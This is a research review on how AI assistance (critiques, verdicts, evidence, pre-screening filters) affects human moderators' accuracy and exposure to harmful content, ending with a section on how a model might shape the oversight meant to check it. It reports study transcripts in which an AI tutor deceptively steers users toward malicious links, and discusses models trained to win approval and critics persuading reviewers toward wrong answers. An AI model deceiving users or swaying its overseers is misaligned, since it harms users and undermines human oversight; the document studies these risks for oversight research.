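None of these studies measured distress, and no published trial seems to have measured both the faults people catch with a critique and how the work affects them. The experiments with summaries and code make it plausible that a critique would help a reviewer notice a violation, but they provide no evidence that it would make the work less upsetting.

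A critique can reduce exposure only if reviewers read less of the original. Saunders and colleagues told people to read only as much of each passage as they needed, but people with critiques took about as long as those without, or slightly longer. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people at higher levels often finished sooner, but they had more text to look at because all the earlier answers and critiques were visible. A moderator in that position would see the harmful post and several descriptions of it.

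The saving could be larger for long conversations. If a critique points to message 31 of 40, a rater might read only that message and the few around it before deciding. But CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation, and a similar critic for harmful material would show the rater the most disturbing words first. A critic could instead describe the words and let the rater choose whether to reveal them, though the description might soften them, as the paraphrases of hateful comments did.

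Judging whether a comment is hateful is also harder than judging whether a program works, because a programmer can often test a reported bug by running the code, while a moderator has to interpret the rule and the context. An AI critic trained to find faults will also tend to produce arguments that a post breaks the rules, which could sway the reviewer much as a pre-label does.

Some harm is also spread across a whole conversation. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and didn't test bugs spread over many lines. An adult who is grooming a child may send forty messages that each look friendly, and the danger appears only in how the messages gradually isolate the child. If the critic misses the pattern, the rater will have to read most of the conversation to find it.

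## Which kinds of AI help mislead people when the AI is wrong?

Labels, explanations and critiques can all help reviewers when they are right, so it matters how badly reviewers do when the help is wrong. Experiments on fact-checking and other difficult questions suggest that people are misled most when a wrong model gives them a verdict with its reasons, and least when they see only the evidence the model found. But when the material is harmful, that evidence is often what reviewers need protection from.

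### How often the model has to be right

Suppose a model is right on a share p of the items a reviewer sees. Its help raises the reviewer's accuracy by g on those items and lowers it by l on the rest:

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Help improves accuracy only if this is above zero, which means:

p > l ÷ (g + l)

If a label raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, the model must be right more than 75% of the time for its labels to help on average. If wrong help doesn't lower accuracy, even a poor model is worth consulting.

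Here p is the model's accuracy on the items that reach the reviewer, which are often the hardest. A model might be right on 95% of all posts but only 60% of those that reviewers see. The label in the example would then lower reviewers' accuracy by 6 points, even though the model's overall record makes it look safe.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested ten versions of a fact-checking task. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate, and the paper compared their answers with those of trained fact-checkers. The full set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users.

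To help the workers, the model split each sentence into claims, searched the web and picked out quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict, so the team could show the workers some of these steps and hide others.

The team measured the model's confidence by having it check each sentence 50 times, discarding badly formatted attempts, and calculating the share of the rest that agreed with the most common verdict. They concentrated on the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less. The model was right on only 60.5% of those, compared with 87.7% of all the sentences.

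About 72 people took part in each of the ten versions. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the model's work, and one saw two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows three of these versions.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
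| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Evidence alone was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the model was right, but made them about 16 points less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. By the formula, this display improves overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 53% of the time. The model was right 60.5% of the time, so people gained about 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

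Showing people a verdict with a confidence score did harm, while showing the verdict alone did no clear harm. The score on these sentences was never above about 62%, and the team had told people to read it as the chance that the model was right. Even so, people apparently found it hard to treat a verdict as little better than chance.

Showing arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the team suspects that people ignored it. People still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasons even when the team offered to double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right.

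One reason the evidence didn't mislead people may be that it was often good. A model can find the right web page and then misread it, and people who see only the page can still reach the right answer. The team sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was wrong, so the results don't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading.

### When would a verdict be the best choice?

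Since the verdict and reasoning help more than evidence alone when the model is right, they should be the better choice if the model is accurate enough. On the figures in the table, the two displays are equally good when:

64 + 15.3p = 45 + 41p, so p ≈ 74%

A model that is right about 76% of the time is as accurate alone as people who see its verdict and reasoning (45 + 41p = 100p, where p is the model's accuracy). Showing people the verdict and reasoning is therefore the most accurate option only when the model is right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Below that range, people do better with the evidence alone, and above it, the model does better without them.

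These boundaries are rough because people would probably respond differently to easier sentences. The team also tried matching the display to the model's confidence, but this was no better than using a single display throughout, probably because the model already outperformed people on the sentences where its verdicts would have helped them most.

### Help that stops helping

The team later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest display, which combined evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

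We would expect this as people get better at a task. Someone who is right on 60% of items without help can gain at most 40 percentage points from good advice and lose at most 60 from bad advice, while someone who is right on 90% can gain at most 10 and lose up to 90. Experience can also teach people when to ignore the advice, which may be why Snapchat's moderators kept their accuracy when some of the highlights were wrong.

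Practice may not fully explain this, since the workers who came back could have been more capable. Still, an employer who tests a tool on new reviewers can't assume it will help them a year later.

### Dividing the work between people and the model

A person and a model show complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. The DeepMind team achieved this by using the model's verdict for sentences where its confidence was above 62% and people's majority vote for the remaining 280.

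| Who judged the 280 difficult sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The model | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 89.3% |
| People shown evidence | 91.3% |

The last arrangement reduced mistakes from about 236 to 167, even though people judged only one sentence in seven. A similar arrangement for harmful material could both reduce exposure and improve accuracy.

The evidence probably contributed less to this than the table suggests. Some of the people who saw it had taken part in earlier rounds, so they had more experience than the unaided group. When experienced people judged the difficult sentences, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. The team also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

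Confidence was a much worse guide in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which collected 1,886 questions, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Without one set of questions that was too easy, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people. Sending people the questions on which the model seemed least reliable raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

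There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts it was useless, since the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. A platform that relied on such a score would fail to send many of the model's mistakes to the people who could correct them.

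The kinds of problems that people and the model each detected may be a better guide. In one set of transcripts, people caught an AI tutor steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. In another, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, while the model detected wrong amounts buried in routine work. The researchers suggest sending cases of manipulation to people and technical threats to the model, but they haven't tested this.

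### Bad advice costs little when people are lost anyway

When 46 people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, with brief explanations, their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%.

People often adopted the model's wrong suggestions, but their accuracy on the questions it got wrong did not fall. It was 24.6%, compared with 19.3% for unaided people, and the difference could be due to chance. The paper calls this over-reliance, but most of these people would have been wrong without the model, and its second suggestion was sometimes right when its first was wrong.

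In the formula, l was about zero, so the help was beneficial overall even though the model was right on only 38% of the questions. This offers platforms little reassurance, because moderators usually judge most posts correctly without help, and wrong help could therefore overturn many more correct judgments.

The average also obscures cases where the suggestions misled people. On 15 of the 191 questions in this part of the study, most unaided people were right, but both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them got the answer wrong. These questions included judging jokes, comparing films and working through tedious logic puzzles. A reviewer deciding whether a post is sarcastic relies on similar cultural knowledge, and one at the end of a long shift may be as tempted to take a shortcut as someone working through a tedious puzzle.

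The benefit also shrinks when several people vote. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, the majority answer was right 43 times without help and 47 times with the two suggestions.

### Splitting a task can lose the question

Another way to avoid giving people a verdict is to have the model break a question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini did this, answered the parts it was confident about and asked people to answer the others. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The table compares how many of these final answers were right with how many a majority vote of unaided people got right.

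| Type of question | Unaided | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching the web (20) | 9 | 11 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles (46) | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 6 | 1 |
| Extremely difficult expert questions (11) | 0 | 2 |
| Possible deception by an AI (17) | 9 | 0 |

Splitting questions worked best when each part could be checked separately. For instance, to find a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events, a person can look up each event in turn. People contributed little to the improvement on long stories, because the model answered almost all the parts itself and scored the same as when it worked alone.

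The deception result is the most worrying for anyone who reviews chatbot transcripts. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the transcript into questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Seventeen transcripts is a very small sample, but getting all of them wrong is surprising for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the transcripts in the full collection were harmless, so even a system that always answered "not suspicious" would normally get some right. The final answers may not have addressed the question.

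A better prompt might fix this by making the model generate questions about suspicious behaviour in every part. But reviewers who each see only part of a conversation could still miss harm that builds gradually, such as grooming.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was usually right, as most reviewers using a good model would. They gave 192 online workers four difficult two-choice questions each, on medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban. The workers could question GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as much as they liked. The model had answered three of each worker's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

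Some oversight experiments assign an adviser the wrong answer half the time, so copying its answers doesn't help. In this study, anyone who copied the model's original answers would have scored 75%. People who talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than copying. Those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not detectably different from copying.

When the model was wrong, people who read the arguments moved less towards its answer and were more often right. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them also gave less accurate estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, apparently because they were less willing to trust a model that was usually right.

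In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Catching contradictions is a sensible strategy against a weak model, but a stronger one may be wrong without contradicting itself.

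### Research can make people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could correct a wrong verdict by looking things up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the freelancers also had a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating.

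The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers whether they were right or wrong, but less so when they were wrong. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of suggestions and 73% with it. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The researchers attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One freelancer found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

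Finding support for an answer means little if one would probably have found it anyway. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure, which is odds of 3 to 1. They find a source that backs up part of the AI's explanation. If such a source turns up in 90% of cases where the answer is right and 80% where it is wrong, the new odds should be:

3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.4 to 1, or about 77%

A person who jumps to 90% after finding the source has mistaken weak evidence for strong evidence.

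The experiment can't show how much of the rise was due to seeing the AI's answer first, because misleading or difficult sources could have had the same effect on someone who had never seen it. Ten people worked without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored below 60%. A larger group without AI help would have made a useful comparison.

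The result is still a reason for caution about tools that show reviewers a verdict and let them open the original if they have doubts, because checking the original may only make them more confident in a wrong verdict.

### Deferring can look like oversight

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that skills such as cross-examining the model had contributed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations for the published version of *Confirmation Bias* and found a less encouraging explanation.

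On a test of factual knowledge, people who questioned the model more did worse. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

This strategy can produce complementarity without anyone checking the model's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows and 70% of those the person doesn't. By deferring on the rest, the person scores:

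40% + 60% × 70% = 82%

If the model instead correctly answers every question the person can, but is still right on 70% overall, it must be right on half of the remaining questions. A person who defers to it on those questions scores 40% + 60% × 50% = 70%, the same as the model. As models correctly answer more of the questions people can answer themselves, people who rely on this strategy stop improving on the model's accuracy.

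Part of the pattern may arise simply because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. The pattern also did not appear in a second task, where people had only five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could rarely have known the answers already. But the reanalysis is a good reason to ask how a team of people and AI achieves a high score. A moderation team could do well by overruling the model only on slang and local politics that its members already know, and still be unable to spot a bad argument about anything else.

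### The evidence is what reviewers need protection from

The evidence in a fact-checking task is usually a harmless quotation from a website, but in moderation it is often the post itself. Blurring, paraphrasing and summarizing all remove some of that evidence, so the reviewer has to rely more on the model's account, the kind of help that misleads people when the model is wrong. The help that best preserves accuracy would expose reviewers to the original threat, slur or injury.

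A good explanation might let reviewers look at the evidence less often without making more mistakes. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a similar idea with 208 people and eight factual claims. Everyone saw a model's verdict and its certainty, and could click to open two evidence documents. One group got nothing more, another also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

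| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people accepted wrong verdicts could be due to chance, so explanations don't always mislead people, at least when the evidence is easy to reach. The explanations did make people look at less of the evidence. If moderators responded the same way, they would open fewer disturbing posts and might still catch most of the model's mistakes.

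There are reasons to doubt that they would. People who didn't want to accept a verdict could choose "do more research", an option that a moderator with a quota may not have. The documents were also harmless, so people skipped them only to save effort. Moderators have a stronger reason not to look, and may accept a weak explanation to avoid seeing a picture of a corpse. Because Warren and colleagues showed everyone the verdict, we can't tell from their experiment how much harm the verdict itself did.

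A more promising approach is to show reviewers the evidence that isn't disturbing. For the video of a street beating with a sarcastic caption, a model could show the rule on posts that condemn violence, a news report about the attack, and earlier posts in which the same user criticized the attackers. For a coded insult, it could show a dictionary entry. The reviewer could check the model against this evidence before deciding whether to watch the video or read the rest of the thread. This is similar to the cues that Guo and colleagues tested, which pointed to a relevant passage without giving a verdict.

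No one seems to have tried this with harmful material. Every kind of help in the DeepMind experiment made people slower, and search results alone slowed them the most. A reviewer who spent that extra time rewatching the video to compare it with the search results would be exposed to more harmful material. The model also selects which evidence to fetch, so if it interprets the sarcastic caption literally, it may not retrieve the posts that would show the reviewer what the user meant.

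## What happens when the model decides which items people see?

Pre-screening, or filtering, keeps some items away from reviewers altogether, whereas with every kind of help described so far, the item still reaches a reviewer with something hidden or added. Pre-screening can reduce exposure more than any blur or summary, but reviewers can't correct the model's decisions on items they never receive.

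### Clearing harmless posts barely reduces exposure

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 are harmful. Instead of having people look at every post, the platform uses a model to clear the ones it rates as harmless and send the rest to reviewers. The model filters well, sending reviewers 1,900 of the harmful posts and only 4,900 of the 98,000 harmless ones.

Reviewers now see 93% fewer posts, but only 5% fewer harmful ones. To spare them more of the harmful posts, the model has to remove some without human review. Suppose it removes the 1,550 highest-scoring posts, of which 1,500 are harmful and 50 harmless.

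| | No model | Model clears posts | Model clears and removes posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts people see | 100,000 | 6,800 | 5,250 |
| Harmful posts people see | 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 |
| Prevalence in their queue | 2% | 28% | 7.6% |
| Harmful posts left up, unseen by reviewers | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts removed, unseen by reviewers | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A filter that only clears posts mostly saves labour. Reviewers' exposure falls by a large amount, here 80%, only when the model also removes harmful posts without a person looking at them. The model then makes 150 mistakes that no reviewer sees. It is right on 99.8% of the posts it decides alone, but it still leaves up one in every 20 harmful posts.

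The 80% figure also describes the whole team, and an individual reviewer may fare worse. Someone who judges 1,000 posts a day would see 20 harmful ones without a model, 279 if the model only clears posts, and 76 if it also removes them. In that last case, if the platform cuts its staff in proportion to the queue, each remaining reviewer sees almost four times as many harmful posts a day as before. Reviewers would benefit only if their employer shortened shifts or limited how many harmful posts each person sees.

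Automatic removal can raise or lower recall, depending on how well reviewers judge the posts the model leaves them. Reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful posts they see would catch 1,800 by looking at everything. If the model clears some posts and removes 1,500 obvious violations, leaving reviewers with 400 harmful posts, the total is 1,500 + 90% × 400 = 1,860, because reviewers can no longer miss any of those 1,500. But if they catch only 70% of the remaining 400, the total falls to 1,780.

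### People miss more when harmful items are rare

People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase scan, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which lowering the prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage search in which misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

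Caruso and colleagues attribute it mainly to a change in how much evidence people require, and much less to a change in how well they can tell targets from other objects. Requiring more evidence can be sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by calling a post harmful only when:

how many times likelier the evidence is in a harmful post than in a harmless one > (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

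The threshold is 49 at a prevalence of 2%, about 12 at 7.6%, and 2.6 at 28%. A reviewer who expects almost every post to be harmless should need strong evidence to decide otherwise. But a platform may consider a missed death threat much worse than a wrongly removed joke, and then it doesn't want reviewers to minimize the total number of mistakes.

People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. A moderator who has just watched fifty harmless videos may skip the end of the next one.

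On this account, a filter that raises prevalence should help reviewers catch a larger share of the harmful posts they see. It might also cause more false alarms, though *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more targets when targets were rare but did not raise more false alarms when they were common.

The prediction depends on feedback. When people learn after each picture whether they were right, they come to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. Without feedback, this bias often disappears. In some classification tasks it reverses, and people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. A moderator who now rarely sees hate speech might start to count rude comments as hateful. Moderators may learn that a decision was wrong only days later, or never, so it is hard to predict which way their judgments would shift.

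The experiments also don't match filtering exactly. Caruso and colleagues compared prevalences of 1–30% with 40–60%, so the example's rise from 2% to 28% falls within their low range. Moderation requires more judgment than looking for a gun in a suitcase, because a moderator may read every word of a comment and still be unsure whether it breaks a rule.

Attempts to reduce the misses have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In content moderation, this would mean showing reviewers extra harmful posts, which would undo some of the filter's benefit.

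Managers can also cause the opposite problem by making reviewers too quick to flag violations. In a mock mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. An employer who reprimands moderators for missed violations, but never for wrongful removals, could have a similar effect.

### The remaining posts are harder

A filter changes the kinds of posts reviewers see, as well as the number of harmful ones. A model can remove a familiar beheading video with little risk. It is more likely to send reviewers news footage of a killing, a slur that the targeted group uses about itself, or a threat that makes sense only to someone who knows the people involved. In the example, the 400 harmful posts that reach reviewers are the ones the model could not confidently remove.

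Reviewers will therefore need longer for each post, and a quota based on the old queue will be too tight. A team's accuracy may also fall after a platform introduces a filter, even if every reviewer is as skilled as before. To judge the change fairly, the platform would have to compare reviewers' accuracy on the same kinds of posts before and after the filter was introduced.

### When should the model decide alone?

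In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) worked out a general rule for dividing cases between people and a model, and tested it on fact-checking. They asked online workers whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Workers could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize.

OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then calibrated the estimates by adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

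In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the estimate on screen. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x), the share of statements people judged correctly when the estimate was x. A model that answers "true" whenever x is above 50% is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The model should therefore decide alone when:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the model's estimate was 50%, it was no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. People and the model were equally accurate at estimates of about 33% and 69%. Outside that range the model was more accurate, so the best arrangement is to give people the statements within the range and leave the rest to the model.

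In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each under several arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the model worked better than giving them all to either one, as the DeepMind team also found when it sent people only the sentences on which its model had low confidence. Showing people the model's estimate for the statements left to them added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. If the same is true of moderation, a platform could avoid anchoring reviewers by sending them the uncertain posts without a label, while losing almost no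 accuracy.

This arrangement also saved a lot of time. People spent an average of 45 seconds on each statement when they judged all of them with the estimate in view. The average across all statements was 16 seconds when people judged only the uncertain ones, without the estimate.

The remaining statements, those in the uncertain group, were harder. Unaided people judged about 64% of them correctly, compared with 69% of all statements. Neither figure is impressive, since someone who always answered "true" would have been right on 65% of all statements.

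People's main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the model would raise it by 0.1. The annotators who readily adopted GPT-4's tags had the opposite problem, and an earlier study found that radiologists judged their own skill about right but gave the AI too little weight. Because these biases vary between groups, a platform would have to measure V(x) with its own moderators before deciding which posts to automate.

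When the cases are harmful, moderators' exposure matters as well as accuracy. Suppose moderators had the same 12-point advantage over a model on posts it rated 50% likely to be harmful. They would have to look at about eight posts, about half of them harmful, to prevent one mistake. Near the upper limit, where people might be only one point more accurate than the model, preventing one mistake would take 100 posts, about two-thirds of them harmful. An employer who counts exposure as a harm should let the model decide more cases than accuracy alone would justify, unless the mistakes are very serious.

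Better models strengthen the case for automation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues project that the best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but that this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. They project that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate. No one judged statements with Sol's help, so these projections assume that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

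However, the rule works only if the model's estimates are calibrated, and a platform needs people's judgments to calibrate them. Suppose teenagers start using an innocent word for a drug. The model might rate their posts as 99% likely to be harmless and clear them all, so no reviewer would see the posts and have a chance to notice the new meaning.

### A trial that could count missed cases

Breast cancer screening is a much better test of AI filtering, because a missed cancer often becomes apparent later. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared this with a system in which AI highlighted suspicious areas and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to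 one method or the other, and the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could explain the difference. The AI system narrowly met the standard the researchers had set before the trial, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

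Screening with AI also found 338 of the 420 cancers in its group (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group. False alarms were about equally common. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found there afterwards, so some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms during those two years.

Even interval cancers are an imperfect measure of mistakes. Radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of them on the earlier scan, according to estimates ecancer cites, and others may have grown since.

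At least one radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so it doesn't support letting a model decide alone. It does suggest that where a platform has two people check each severe case, a model could reduce exposure by choosing which cases need only one. A person would still see every case. This wouldn't help with the many posts that only one person reviews anyway.

In cancer screening, a later diagnosis can reveal a case that a model missed, but moderation has no similar way to reveal the posts that a model wrongly cleared. Platforms learn of some misses when users report them, but the members of a private group that trades abuse images are unlikely to report one another. Appeals can reveal wrongful removals, but many people won't appeal, and those who do may not be typical. Experienced moderators may also disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and they have no test that can settle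 the question as a biopsy can for cancer.

A platform could still copy the trial's design by randomly assigning posts to human review or to the filter, then having people judge a random sample of all posts, including those the model had cleared. Without that sample, the platform would know very little about the 100 harmful posts that the model left up in the example.

### What companies already leave to AI

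In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's harm labels with a model's judgments. They gave a model a list of written principles and had it criticize and revise its own harmful answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and the researchers used these choices to train the chatbot. People still labeled answers for helpfulness. The method spared them from comparing thousands of harmful answers, but a mistaken choice by the model could go into the training data without anyone seeing it.

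Social media companies have since moved more of their moderation to AI. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain as it relied more on automation. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would use fewer outside contractors and more advanced AI systems, including for "repetitive reviews of graphic content". People will still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

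Meta has moved content review from people to AI quickly. By June, it had replaced about half of the review requests that once went to people, and it planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Hutchinson (2026) also notes in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta put AI's share of its content review at 50%.

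Meta told the *Guardian* in November that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations (quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the system, and monitors its accuracy afterwards. The company does not describe the sample of posts or how it settles disagreements.

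These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how many violations the systems miss. Finding 10% more violations than people do would mean catching 88% of them if people caught 80%, but only 55% if people caught half.

An average can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language. A model that made 30% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for 80% of posts, and 55% more in the rest, would still make 13% fewer overall.

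Employees' complaints suggest this could be happening. According to Harrison Dupré, unnamed staff told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that break no rule. An insider quoted by the *Financial Times* made a similar complaint in June and said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. The staff gave no error rates, and people inside a company mostly hear about the cases that go wrong. But their account and Meta's average could both be true, and Meta could help settle the question by publishing results for each language and type of violation.

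Staff also told the *Guardian* that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. This would weaken one of the few ways that Meta can learn about wrongful removals, since fewer successful appeals could mean either that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that users have given up appealing.

Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced in a quarter. The percentage is small partly because the total includes all the items that nobody considered removing. The 50 wrongful removals in the example are 0.05% of the 100,000 posts, and even 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million.

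Meta estimates how much harmful material stays up by labelling samples of content, and the estimate depends on who labels them. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work. It now plans to use AI in these measurements too. If the AI that labels the samples and the AI that enforces the rules misinterpret the same slang, both will miss the same harmful posts, and the published estimate will be too low.

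Meta's announcements also include no figures on how much graphic material its reviewers see or how they are coping. Contractors who lose their jobs will no longer see any, but those who remain could see more each day, as in the example. Meta could check this by counting the harmful items each reviewer sees per shift before and after AI takes over part of the queue.

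## Can a model shape the judgments meant to check it?

Meta's plan to measure its AI moderation with more AI is one example of a wider problem. A model that helps people check its own work, or the work of a model like it, could affect their judgment in three ways:

- Shared blind spots: a critic that resembles the model it checks overlooks the same faults, so the reviewer never hears about them.
- Training for approval: developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to produce answers that only look right.
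- Persuasion: a model argues for a wrong answer, and the reviewer accepts it.

Experiments show clearly that an AI adviser can talk people out of correct answers. Researchers have measured shared mistakes across hundreds of models, but have rarely studied how these mistakes affect human reviewers. The evidence on training models for approval is weaker than it first appeared.

### Different models make the same mistakes

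Suppose a chatbot gives a user advice that would help them stalk someone, and a critic checks the transcript before a human rater reads it. Let s be the share of the chatbot's mistakes that the critic is bound to repeat, and m the share of the others that it misses:

share of mistakes that get past the critic = s + (1 − s) × m

A critic that repeats half of the chatbot's mistakes and misses 20% of the rest lets 60% of them through, compared with 20% if it repeated none.

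Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But when more accurate models were wrong, they also agreed with each other more often, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure of similarity.

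Asking several models may therefore help less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models can lower a majority vote's accuracy even if their mistakes are unrelated, but here the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

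The clearest example from content moderation is about the word "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that most raters had considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled 12% toxic if they contained no second-person word and 51% if they contained four or more. The corresponding figures for a single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

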